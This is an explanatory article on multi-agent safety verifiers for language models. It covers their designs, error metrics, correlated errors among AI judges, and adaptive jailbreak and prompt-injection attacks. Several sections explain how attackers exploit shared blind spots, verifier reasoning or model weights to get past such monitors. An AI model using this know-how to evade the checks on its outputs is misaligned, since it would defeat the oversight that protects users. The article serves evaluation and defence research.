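# Robustness of multi-agent safety verifiers against architecture-aware adaptive attacks

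## What is a multi-agent safety verifier?

A multi-agent safety verifier is a group of language-model instances with separate roles that jointly decide whether to allow or block an AI system's output. One instance may look for harmful content in an answer, another may assess what the user is trying to achieve, and a third may read both assessments and decide. The model being checked is called the target model. In a chatbot, the target model writes the replies, and the verifier checks them before they reach the user.

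An agent in a multi-agent safety verifier is usually a language model running under its own written instructions, and one underlying model can fill every role. For example, *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents that may all share a single model.

Developers also have simpler tools for this job. A guard classifier, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or WildGuard, is a single model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Guard classifiers are efficient, but changing their safety rules can require retraining. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare company that wants its assistant to explain general wellness but refuse to diagnose. A classifier trained to reject all medical questions would need retraining to apply that rule. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives written criteria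 along with the text to assess and returns a score or a verdict, so a change of policy requires only new instructions. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews how such judges developed from single models into debating groups and committees, largely because a single model brings a single set of biases. A multi-agent safety verifier applies this group approach to deciding whether to deliver an answer.

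### From prompt to decision

Suppose an office manager asks the company's AI assistant for a short lesson on phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. The lesson should include a sample message with the warning signs marked. The request is harmless, but safety systems easily misjudge such requests because the prompt names a crime and a good answer contains what looks like a real phishing message.

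The target model writes the lesson, and the application withholds it while the verifier runs. An analyst, a component that assesses one aspect of the exchange, checks the user's intent and finds a teaching purpose, an audience of colleagues and no intended victim. Another analyst checks the answer for harm and finds a sample message that imitates no real company, contains no working link and has a note beside each suspicious feature. In some designs, the analysts then read each other's assessments and may revise their own. The final judge, the component that makes the decision, reads the analysts' assessments and returns "allow", and the application sends the lesson to the office manager.

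Suppose the target model had instead answered the same prompt with a ready-to-send message in the name of a real bank, without annotations. The assessment of intent would stay the same, but the assessment of harm would change, and the final judge would have to resolve the conflict. A filter that read only the prompt could not distinguish the two cases, and one that read only the answer would have to infer the purpose of the sample message without the prompt. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifier that starts from this gap between intent in the prompt and harm in the answer.

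### Four arrangements

Published systems connect their components in four main ways. The differences matter for security because they determine which components read text that an attacker wrote.

The simplest arrangement, used by AegisLLM, puts one filter before the target model and another after it. An orchestrator reads the user's query and sends it either to the responder, which is the target model, or to a deflector, which refuses. If the responder answers, an evaluator checks the query and the answer together. If the evaluator objects, the query goes back to the orchestrator along with the objection, and the deflector takes over. The deflector receives only a flag for the question type, not the query itself. It returns a stock refusal to a free-form question and a random choice to a multiple-choice one. Cai and colleagues designed the system both to resist attacks and to make a model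 behave as if it lacked certain hazardous knowledge. Researchers test for the latter with multiple-choice questions, so a random choice makes sense there.

Their worked example is a borderline case. A user asks for effective ways to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The orchestrator lets the question through, the responder describes a standard model of the stages of an intrusion, the evaluator flags the answer, and the user receives a refusal. Whether a verdict is correct depends on the policy that the components receive. This refusal is correct under a configuration that restricts cybersecurity knowledge, but most people would call it a mistake in a general-purpose assistant.

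Other designs divide the question among specialised analysts and leave the decision to a final judge. *AutoDefense* (2024) describes an early version, built to defend against harmful prompts, with an intention analyser, a prompt analyser, a judge and a coordinator that manages their exchange. None of them sees the user's prompt, which the designers withheld because it might contain text that tricks the checking models too. The prompt analyser instead infers from the answer what the prompt may have been. The drawback is that, in the phishing example, the judge would never see the office manager's explanation. By contrast, Thota and colleagues show both the prompt and the answer to every component, which supplies the context but also exposes them all to the attacker's wording.

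*RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a critic to the analysts. An auditor checks the prompt and answer against explicit safety rules, and a detector checks them for harm that breaks no explicit rule. The critic challenges their opinions, they revise, and after at most three rounds an arbiter that took no part in the discussion reads the whole record and decides. In the paper's example, the auditor first passes an answer because it contains no forbidden terms, the detector recognises a euphemism for an illegal drug, and the auditor changes its verdict after the critic objects. Each of the four roles ran on a different model: GPT-5, Grok-3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues built RADAR to grade answers in safety evaluations. They leave real-time use to future work because several rounds of discussion take considerable computing power.

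In a debate, the components argue opposing sides. CourtGuard assigns one instance to argue that an answer is dangerous and another to argue that it is acceptable. Suleymanov and colleagues call the two the attacker and the defender, but "critic" is a less confusing name for the "attacker" because it is part of the verifier. Before the debate, a search step retrieves the three policy excerpts most relevant to the exchange, and both sides must base their arguments on them. After two rounds, the judge reads the request, the answer and the full debate, then gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for breach of policy and one for practical danger. A fixed rule adds the scores and labels a total of 2 or 3 safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe. An answer that clearly violates policy (3) but poses little practical danger (1) is therefore borderline. Anyone using CourtGuard to block answers would have to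 decide whether to block the borderline ones.

CourtGuard is designed to let an operator change the safety policy by swapping documents. To test this, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the AI safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and ran the system on 100 Wikipedia edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly without retraining.

Members of a voting panel don't need to communicate. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) assembled six open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained weights) from five model families. Each model labels the same item safe or unsafe without seeing the others' votes, and the panel flags the item when at least four of the six vote "unsafe". Hu and Qu built the panel for experiments on what happens to a majority vote when every member first reads the same misleading message.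 Researchers also commonly use voting as a baseline for more elaborate designs. In Suleymanov and colleagues' own comparison, a voting ensemble's average accuracy was within about one percentage point of CourtGuard's.

### Two meanings of "judge"

The final judge in a verifier is part of the defence. It runs while the user waits and determines whether they get the answer. Researchers also use the word "judge" for the model or person that decides, in an evaluation, whether an attack succeeded. This scoring judge works on saved answers and does not block any of them.

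One experiment often contains both a verifier inside the defence and a judge that scores the results. In the AegisLLM study, the evaluator inside the system helps decide what the user sees, and a separate fine-tuned model scores the output. If the same model did both jobs, a harmful answer that slipped past the defence would probably also be scored as harmless.

A scoring judge and a verifier also need different instructions. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), a scoring judge sorts each saved answer into one of three classes: concrete help with a harmful aim, refusal, or neither. "Neither" includes useful answers to benign questions, irrelevant answers, and empty answers, and the judge is instructed that this class does not mean the answer is safe. A verifier must either allow or block an answer, so it cannot leave the answer's safety undecided.

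A group of models can have the same structure whether it defends a system or only scores results. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three language models vote on the experimental results much as a safety panel would, but they don't defend anything. RADAR is also a scoring judge by purpose, although its structure would suit a verifier. Its accuracy on saved answers is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who could see its verdicts and try again.

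### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attacks on these systems fall into two broad groups. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt meant to draw out content that the target model would normally refuse to produce. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the system processes for someone else. If the office manager asks the assistant to summarise an incoming email that contains text designed to redirect the assistant, the manager is the victim. An analyst that examined only the manager's intent would correctly find nothing wrong, so another component would have to catch the attack.

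Papers do not make this distinction consistently. Thota and colleagues also count override instructions typed by the user as "direct" prompt injection, and Cai and colleagues classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Readers comparing results across papers have to check who the attacker was in each.

### Attack success rate, miss rate and false positive rate

Three rates describe how well a verifier performs. To define them, suppose evaluators make 200 attack attempts and 200 legitimate requests. The target model refuses 120 of the attacks and produces harmful answers to the other 80.

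| Exchange | Total | Verifier allows | Verifier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, harmful answer | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Attack, target model refused | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Legitimate request, harmless answer | 200 | 188 | 12 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks in which harmful output gets through. Here it is 8 out of 200, or 4%, compared with 40% without the verifier. Some researchers count harmful goals instead of attempts. If the 200 attempts were five tries at each of 40 goals, and the eight successes each achieved a different goal, the ASR by goal would be 8 out of 40, or 20%. A reported ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was calculated by attempt or by goal.

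The miss rate is the share of unsafe exchanges that the verifier passes, which here is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Chen and colleagues call this the "false negative rate". The miss rate measures only the verifier, while the ASR also depends on the target model. If a more cautious target model refused 180 of the 200 attacks, a verifier with the same 10% miss rate would pass 2 of the 20 unsafe exchanges. The ASR would fall from 4% to 1% even though the verifier had not improved.

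The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate exchanges that the verifier wrongly blocks, here 12 out of 200, or 6%. It is necessary because a verifier can get a perfect score of zero on both the ASR and the miss rate by blocking everything. That verifier would have an FPR of 100%, since it would also block every legitimate exchange, including the office manager's lesson.

Less extreme versions of this trade-off appear in real results. Cai and colleagues compared several defences for the model Llama-3-8B on StrongREJECT, a benchmark where a lower score indicates better resistance to attack, and on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look suspicious. Without any defence, the model scored 0.078 on StrongREJECT and fully refused 7.1% of the harmless prompts. Self-Reminders, a method that adds a safety reminder to the user's prompt, would rank first on attack resistance alone,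 with a score of 0.015, but with it the model refused 55.7% of the harmless prompts. With AegisLLM, the model scored 0.038 and refused 7.9%.

An FPR also depends on which legitimate requests the evaluators include. The six models in Hu and Qu's panel wrongly flagged 36.4% of benign items on average when judging alone, and a majority vote over the same judgements flagged 21.6%. Some test items were chosen to look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Both rates would be intolerable in a commercial product, but ordinary users presumably send fewer dangerous-looking requests, so these rates don't reliably predict how many customers an operator would turn away.

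## Why might several verifiers be harder to fool than one?

The case for a multi-agent safety verifier rests on four premises: an attack must fool every component at once, wording that disguises a harmful request does not also disguise the answer, the components fail on different inputs, and the combining step keeps a warning raised by only one component. If all four were true, a few mediocre components could add up to a strong verifier. Whether each premise holds depends on the design, and the evidence is weakest for the premise that components fail on different inputs.

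### How many components must an attacker fool?

Whether several verifiers are harder to fool than one depends on the rule that combines their verdicts. Under a block-if-any rule, the verifier blocks an exchange when any component flags it, so an attacker has to fool every component. AegisLLM works roughly this way, since either of its two filters can send a query to refusal. Under a block-if-all rule, the verifier blocks an exchange only when every component flags it, so an attacker has to fool only one. Majority rules lie in between. For example, an attacker needs three "safe" votes to get past Hu and Qu's six-member panel. Designs with a final judge follow no fixed rule. The judge may allow an answer that every analyst flagged, so in principle an attacker has to mislead only the judge.

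Suppose two components each miss 20% of unsafe exchanges and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. Under the block-if-any rule, an unsafe exchange gets through only if both components miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. A legitimate exchange gets through only if neither component flags it (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%), so the FPR is 19%. The block-if-all rule catches an unsafe exchange only if both components flag it (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%), so it misses 36%. It blocks a legitimate exchange only if both components wrongly flag it (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so the FPR is 1%.

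With three such components and a majority rule, an unsafe exchange gets through if at least two components miss it. If each has a miss rate of m, the probability that exactly two miss is 3m²(1 − m), because there are three possible pairs, and the probability that all three miss is m³. The total is 3m² − 2m³, or 10.4% when m is 20%. By the same formula, the majority vote has an FPR of 2.8% when each component has an FPR of 10%.

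The general formulas below apply to n independent components with miss rates m₁ to mₙ and false positive rates f₁ to fₙ. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of n.

| Rule | Miss rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Block-if-any | m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ) |
| Block-if-all | 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) … (1 − mₙ) | f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ |
| Majority (n odd, equal rates) | Sum of C(n, k) mᵏ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for all k above n/2 | The same sum with f in place of m |

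Under the block-if-any rule, an exchange passes the verifier only if it passes every component, so the verifier never misses more than its best component does alone. This guarantee does not require the components to be independent, but it no longer holds if they read each other's assessments and change their verdicts.

However, the lower miss rate comes with a higher FPR. A developer who can tolerate an FPR of 19% could instead make a single component stricter until it wrongly flags 19% of legitimate requests. That component would probably miss fewer than 20% of unsafe exchanges. A fair test of the second component's value would compare the pair with this stricter single component.

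### Does a single warning survive?

A majority vote ignores warnings from a minority of verifiers, so it can miss many invalid outputs when most verifiers tend to approve whatever they read. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes this problem in a group of 14 language-model validators that marked outputs as valid or invalid. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs. When any four validators could veto an output, the group caught 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. It still missed more than two thirds of the invalid outputs because the validators shared a bias towards approval.

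Voting cannot repair such a bias. If three independent components each miss 70% of unsafe exchanges, then by the majority formula their vote misses 78.4%, more than one component alone.

A final judge sometimes needs to overrule a warning raised by only one analyst. In the phishing lesson, an analyst that sees only the realistic fraudulent message may well flag it, and the judge should be able to accept the teaching purpose as an explanation. But an attacker can supply a false explanation, and a judge that accepts it will dismiss a correct warning.

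### Does a disguised request produce a disguised answer?

An attacker can describe a request in almost any way, but a harmful answer must still be useful to the attacker. A fraudulent message in a bank's name, for example, must look like it came from the bank, whatever reason the attacker gave for requesting it. A verifier that checks the answer should therefore be harder to fool than one that checks the request.

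*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) supports this idea with an experiment on AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. One judge read the record of the agent's actions and its final message. A second judge could not see that record and instead inspected the files and other traces the agent left behind. Both used the same model, definitions of harm and reasoning budget. When the experimenters changed only the framing of the task, the first judge's verdicts flipped, while the second's remained stable.

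In the same experiment, a judge with access to both sources gathered less evidence and missed more harm than the judge that saw only the results. This supports using separate components with restricted views over designs like that of Thota and colleagues, in which every component reads both the prompt and the answer. The result may not carry over fully to chatbots, because a text answer is easier to disguise than a changed file. The study also does not propose its judge for live monitoring.

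*TRACE* (2026) provides counter-evidence. It compares how 18 guard classifiers judge prompts, a model's written reasoning and its final answers. The same family of disguises lowered performance most at all three stages. The premise therefore seems sound for disguises that misstate the purpose of a request, but much less so for those that change the form of the text throughout the exchange.

### What happens when errors are correlated?

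Components have correlated errors when they fail on the same inputs more often than independent failures would. Researchers express this as a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when two components with equal error rates always fail together. For two components, the probability that both miss an unsafe exchange is:

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

When both miss rates are 20%, the probability that both components miss an exchange simplifies to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of 0.3 gives 8.8%, more than twice the 4% expected if misses were independent. Each component then misses 44% of the exchanges that the other misses, instead of 20%.

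With three or more components, the correlation between pairs is not enough to determine the result, so the calculation needs a further assumption. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a beta-binomial model for juries of language models, in which some items are harder than others for every judge and how much their difficulty varies depends on ρ. Under this model, the miss rate for a majority vote of three components in the example is 16.4%, not far below the 20% for a single component.

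| Arrangement | Miss rate, ρ = 0 | FPR, ρ = 0 | Miss rate, ρ = 0.3 | FPR, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Two, block-if-any | 4% | 19% | 8.8% | 16.3% |
| Two, block-if-all | 36% | 1% | 31.2% | 3.7% |
| Three, majority | 10.4% | 2.8% | 16.4% | 7.3% |

Correlated errors make every arrangement perform more like a single component. The block-if-any rule loses much of its advantage in miss rate, but its FPR also falls slightly because the components more often flag the same legitimate requests.

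The correlation can also be negative, and designers give analysts separate roles in the hope that it will be. If the harm analyst caught every exchange that the intent analyst missed, the pair would miss nothing under a block-if-any rule. In the example, where each analyst misses 20% alone, this requires a correlation of −0.25. Whether real analysts come close to this has to be tested, and most of the available evidence comes from panels whose members all do the same job.

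### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced the same question decades before language models. Duplicating hardware improves reliability because parts wear out roughly independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this reasoning does not automatically apply to software, where failures come from design faults. Some engineers nevertheless proposed running several independently written programs and accepting the majority's output.

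Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

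The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The shared faults were mostly misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but can fail with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since these involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, and that testing removes individual slips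 more readily than common misconceptions.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested, and did not claim that multiple versions are useless. Proponents of the method still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating the work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high levels of reliability. Anyone who multiplied small miss rates together to claim that a verifier fails once in a million exchanges would face the same difficulty.

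### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a platform for sharing AI models, and from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a HuggingFace question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and, where the data allowed, shared architectures.

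These percentages cannot be used in the formulas above because they describe which wrong answer two models choose when both fail, and an allow-or-block decision has only one wrong answer. They do suggest that models from different companies have learned similar misconceptions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a correction for accuracy, because two accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing in common. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, their similarity is 0.5. The measure that Goel and colleagues developed extends this calculation to several answer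 options and to the probabilities that models assign to them.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. In another experiment, nine judge models marked free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the marked model's accuracy. A verifier component that resembles the target model may likewise accept the target model's mistakes. However, the experiments used knowledge and reasoning questions, and Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

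More recent studies measured the error correlations that the formulas require. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas Kohli's independence model predicted fewer than one. Kohli calculates the effective number of votes as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This gives about 2.2 for the panel, and adding judges at the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

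Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, including on safety data. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91–93% of 400 pairs from a general benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was correct 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. If misses in the two-component example had a correlation of 0.60, the block-if-any miss rate would be 13.6% instead of 4%.

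Hu and Qu's panel shows a similar pattern for false alarms. A majority of its six members wrongly flagged 21.6% of benign items, compared with about 13% if they had erred independently at their average rate. Part of the excess presumably comes from the test items that were designed to look dangerous.

### What makes errors correlated?

The most obvious cause of correlated errors is a shared base model. In Kim and colleagues' data from HuggingFace, pairs of models with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from one model with different random seeds and found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A system such as AegisLLM, whose four agents may all run on one model, is therefore particularly prone to shared errors. Choosing models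 from different companies helps less than one might expect, since the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies.

Similar training data can leave the same gaps in separately developed models. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measures how well guard classifiers apply the safety policies of online platforms. On Instagram's policies, their average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, with a maximum of 1). With an average that low, most of the classifiers must be weak on identity misrepresentation, so adding another from the same group would probably not fill the gap.

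Components also share the text they read. A misleading passage in the prompt reaches every component that sees it, which is why AutoDefense withholds the prompt. Components may also share instructions. If every analyst works from a policy that omits some type of harm, they will all let that harm through.

Rewording the instructions does little to reduce the correlation between judges. Kohli's result barely changed when all nine judges received a differently worded prompt, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles were as strongly correlated as judges with the same style. But in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), panels of three judges reduced average bias by 37.0% in sentiment ratings and 34.6% in toxicity ratings when both the model and other design settings could vary.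 These panels always did better than panels that varied only the model.

None of these studies tests the separation of roles in a multi-agent safety verifier. Their judges all answer the same question, while a verifier's intent analyst and harm analyst answer different ones. This difference is the best reason to think the analysts' errors might be less correlated than those of a voting panel.

Mixing different kinds of component also appears to help. In Hossain and colleagues' general benchmark, the error correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model was only 0.07. On the safety pairs, adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised majority accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines components that differ more. It pairs an external classifier, which reads the text of an exchange, with a probe, a small classifier that reads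 the target model's internal activity. This pair had a lower ASR than either part alone, while combining two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. Scores were also less correlated within this pair than between the two external classifiers.

### Why are averages not enough?

A miss rate is measured on a sample of exchanges, but an attacker chooses what to send. Even an unskilled attacker benefits from trying repeatedly. If every attempt produces a harmful answer and has the same independent chance of passing, an attacker facing a verifier that misses 4% of harmful answers has about an even chance of at least one success after 17 attempts. At a miss rate of 8.8%, that takes eight attempts.

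Skilled attackers can do much better than random sampling because they look for weaknesses. Suppose two verifiers each miss one unsafe exchange in 10,000, but one fails unpredictably while the other passes everything in some unusual category of request. An attacker who discovers that category can defeat the second verifier every time. A security evaluation therefore has to establish how hard it is to find an input that every component misses, which can't be determined from how often such inputs appear in a test set.

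Test sets can overstate a classifier's accuracy even without a determined attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guard classifier Qwen3Guard-8B was 85.3% accurate on a full test set but only 33.8% on prompts that did not come from public datasets.

In a classic image-recognition study, *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one against adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier mislabel them. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and its defences, then measured how much the attacker had to alter each image. If the combined defence were strong, the attacker should have needed alterations large enough to be obvious.

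One defence, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's output on the original image with its output on simplified copies. Its developers reported 99.74% detection accuracy on images of handwritten digits, half of them altered by a static attack. He et al. fooled the classifier and evaded detection on every digit image they tried. This took only 23% more alteration than defeating the stronger of the two simplification methods alone. Another defence combined a general classifier with classifiers specialising in commonly confused categories. Fooling it took 81% more alteration than fooling an undefended classifier, but the attack again succeeded on every image.

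The third case in He et al. is the closest to a block-if-any verifier. It combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. An attacker had to alter images 60% more than with no detector, but people still could not see the changes. To find out why the three detectors added so little protection, He et al. designed images to fool one detector and tested them on the others.

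| Images designed to fool | Also fooled Gong's detector | Also fooled Metzen's detector | Also fooled Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector caught almost none of the images that already fooled one of the other two, though images designed to fool Feinman's detector usually failed against the others. The attacker could still defeat the combination by searching for images that fooled all three detectors at once.

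The result from He et al. shows that combining several weak defences does not always produce a strong one, but it does not prove that multi-agent safety verifiers will fail in the same way. Their attacker knew every internal parameter and could calculate which small changes to an image would help. Someone attacking a verifier through a chat window has much less information and cannot make invisibly small changes to text.

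Later work has looked for conditions under which combining defences helps. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes image classifiers built from many weak defences, each trained on differently transformed images. It notes that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every attacker and relies on larger, more diverse collections. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) uses theory to compare the expected error of one classifier with that of a pair on easily confused examples. Published verifiers often have only two to four components, so ATHENA's warning about small collections applies to them more directly than its case for large ones.

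Two language-model safeguards may each be vulnerable when an attacker seeks the same harmful behaviour from them separately, yet no single prompt may defeat both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes these two cases. In a deployed system one prompt has to pass every safeguard, so the study takes the prompts that a search found against each safeguard and tests them on all the others. This test has the same limit as He and colleagues' similar comparison of detectors, because prompts designed to defeat one safeguard may transfer poorly even when a search aimed at the whole system would succeed.

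## What makes an attack adaptive, and what does an adaptive evaluation involve?

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. The attacker studies the defence's design, observes how the defended system responds, or does both. A static attack is a fixed set of prompts collected without regard to the defence being tested. Developers often rely on static attacks because they are easy to run and repeat, but many defences that stopped nearly every static attack have failed against adaptive ones.

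### Two meanings of "adaptive"

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". Machine-learning researchers tend to call an attack adaptive when the attacker knows how the defence works, which the paper terms "defense-adaptive". Security researchers tend to call an attack adaptive when the attacker refines it by repeatedly interacting with the target, which the paper terms "iterative-adaptive".

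A defense-adaptive attack on a multi-agent safety verifier is architecture-aware, meaning that the attacker knows, for example, which analysts the verifier uses and what the final judge reads. An iterative attacker may know none of this and simply change the prompt after each refusal.

Other papers use "adaptive" in either sense. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, define an adaptive attack as one designed after full disclosure of the defence. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, use the term for an attacker that learns from the defender's earlier responses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recommend that evaluators use attackers who tailor their strategy to the defence's design and devote considerable resources to improving that strategy.

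PIPETTE is a method for training AI agents to resist prompt injection, and its threat model assumes that the attacker knows the defence. However, the two automated searches in its main experiment had no instructions specific to PIPETTE and learned about it only from the agent's behaviour. They succeeded on 0% to 10% of tasks. This is evidence that PIPETTE resists iterative attacks of that strength, but it does not show how PIPETTE would fare against an attacker who had read the paper.

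### How much does the attacker know?

An attacker's knowledge of a multi-agent safety verifier can be ranked in five increasing levels: nothing, the components' roles, their instructions, their outputs, and their weights.

An attacker who knows nothing about the verifier can only experiment. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest whose participants were close to this position, because the organisers did not tell them a defence might be present.

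An attacker who knows the components' roles can plan. In the phishing example, the attacker would realise that a believable purpose is not enough, because a separate analyst reads the answer. Nasr and colleagues gave one of their automated attackers comparable knowledge by supplying it with the methodology section of each defence's paper.

An attacker who has the components' instructions can build a copy of the verifier and test attacks on it without querying the real system. The copy will be imperfect if the attacker doesn't know which models the operator uses.

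An attacker who sees the components' verdicts, scores and written reasoning during the attack learns more from each failed attempt. Most products would presumably show only a refusal, though even a refusal can sometimes reveal which component caused it. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) tested a defence against an attacker who could read its reasoning.

An attacker who has a component's weights can calculate which changes to a text will move that component towards the desired verdict. Zhan and colleagues assumed this level of access, which is realistic for a verifier built from open-weight models, such as Hu and Qu's panel.

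Attackers don't always gain these levels of access in order. An attacker might see a component's verdicts without knowing its instructions, or have the weights of an open-weight analyst but not those of a proprietary final judge. A threat model for a multi-agent safety verifier therefore has to state the attacker's access to each component.

Nasr and colleagues use three broader settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can observe its internal states. In the first of two black-box settings, the attacker sees the model's output and the probabilities the model assigns to it. In the second, the attacker sees only the final text or label.

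### Why assume an informed attacker?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained a full description of it, and that its security should depend on a secret key that its users can easily change. Nasr and colleagues follow this tradition in assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

Real attackers may know much less, but there are good reasons to assume this knowledge in a test. Designs become public through papers, leaks and former employees, and an operator can't replace a verifier's architecture as easily as a password. An attacker who probes a product for a year may also work out details that an evaluator with two weeks would need to be told.

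A multi-agent safety verifier usually has no equivalent of a key. Some defences against prompt injection do rely on a secret, and results for one of them, MELON, give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a dummy task the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON concludes that the call came from an injected instruction. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on the model Llama-3.3-70B. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and its implementation.

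One objection is that testing against a well-informed attacker with a large budget tells an operator little about ordinary misuse. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They say they are testing whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break, and that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. But they do not accept the need for a modest amount of computation as real protection. In their view, a defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours is not secure in the way that a good cipher is.

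### What did researchers learn from image classifiers?

Researchers protecting image classifiers from adversarial examples ran into the same problem several years earlier. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences that had appeared at leading conferences. The studies they cite include *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr and colleagues (2020). Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks but had not adapted those attacks fully enough to expose the defences' weaknesses.

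The main lesson was that a convincing evaluation needs an attack closely tailored to the defence under test. Another was that training a model on a fixed set of attacks protects it poorly against new ones. Nasr and colleagues say that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks throughout training, and then only against the types of attack they had used.

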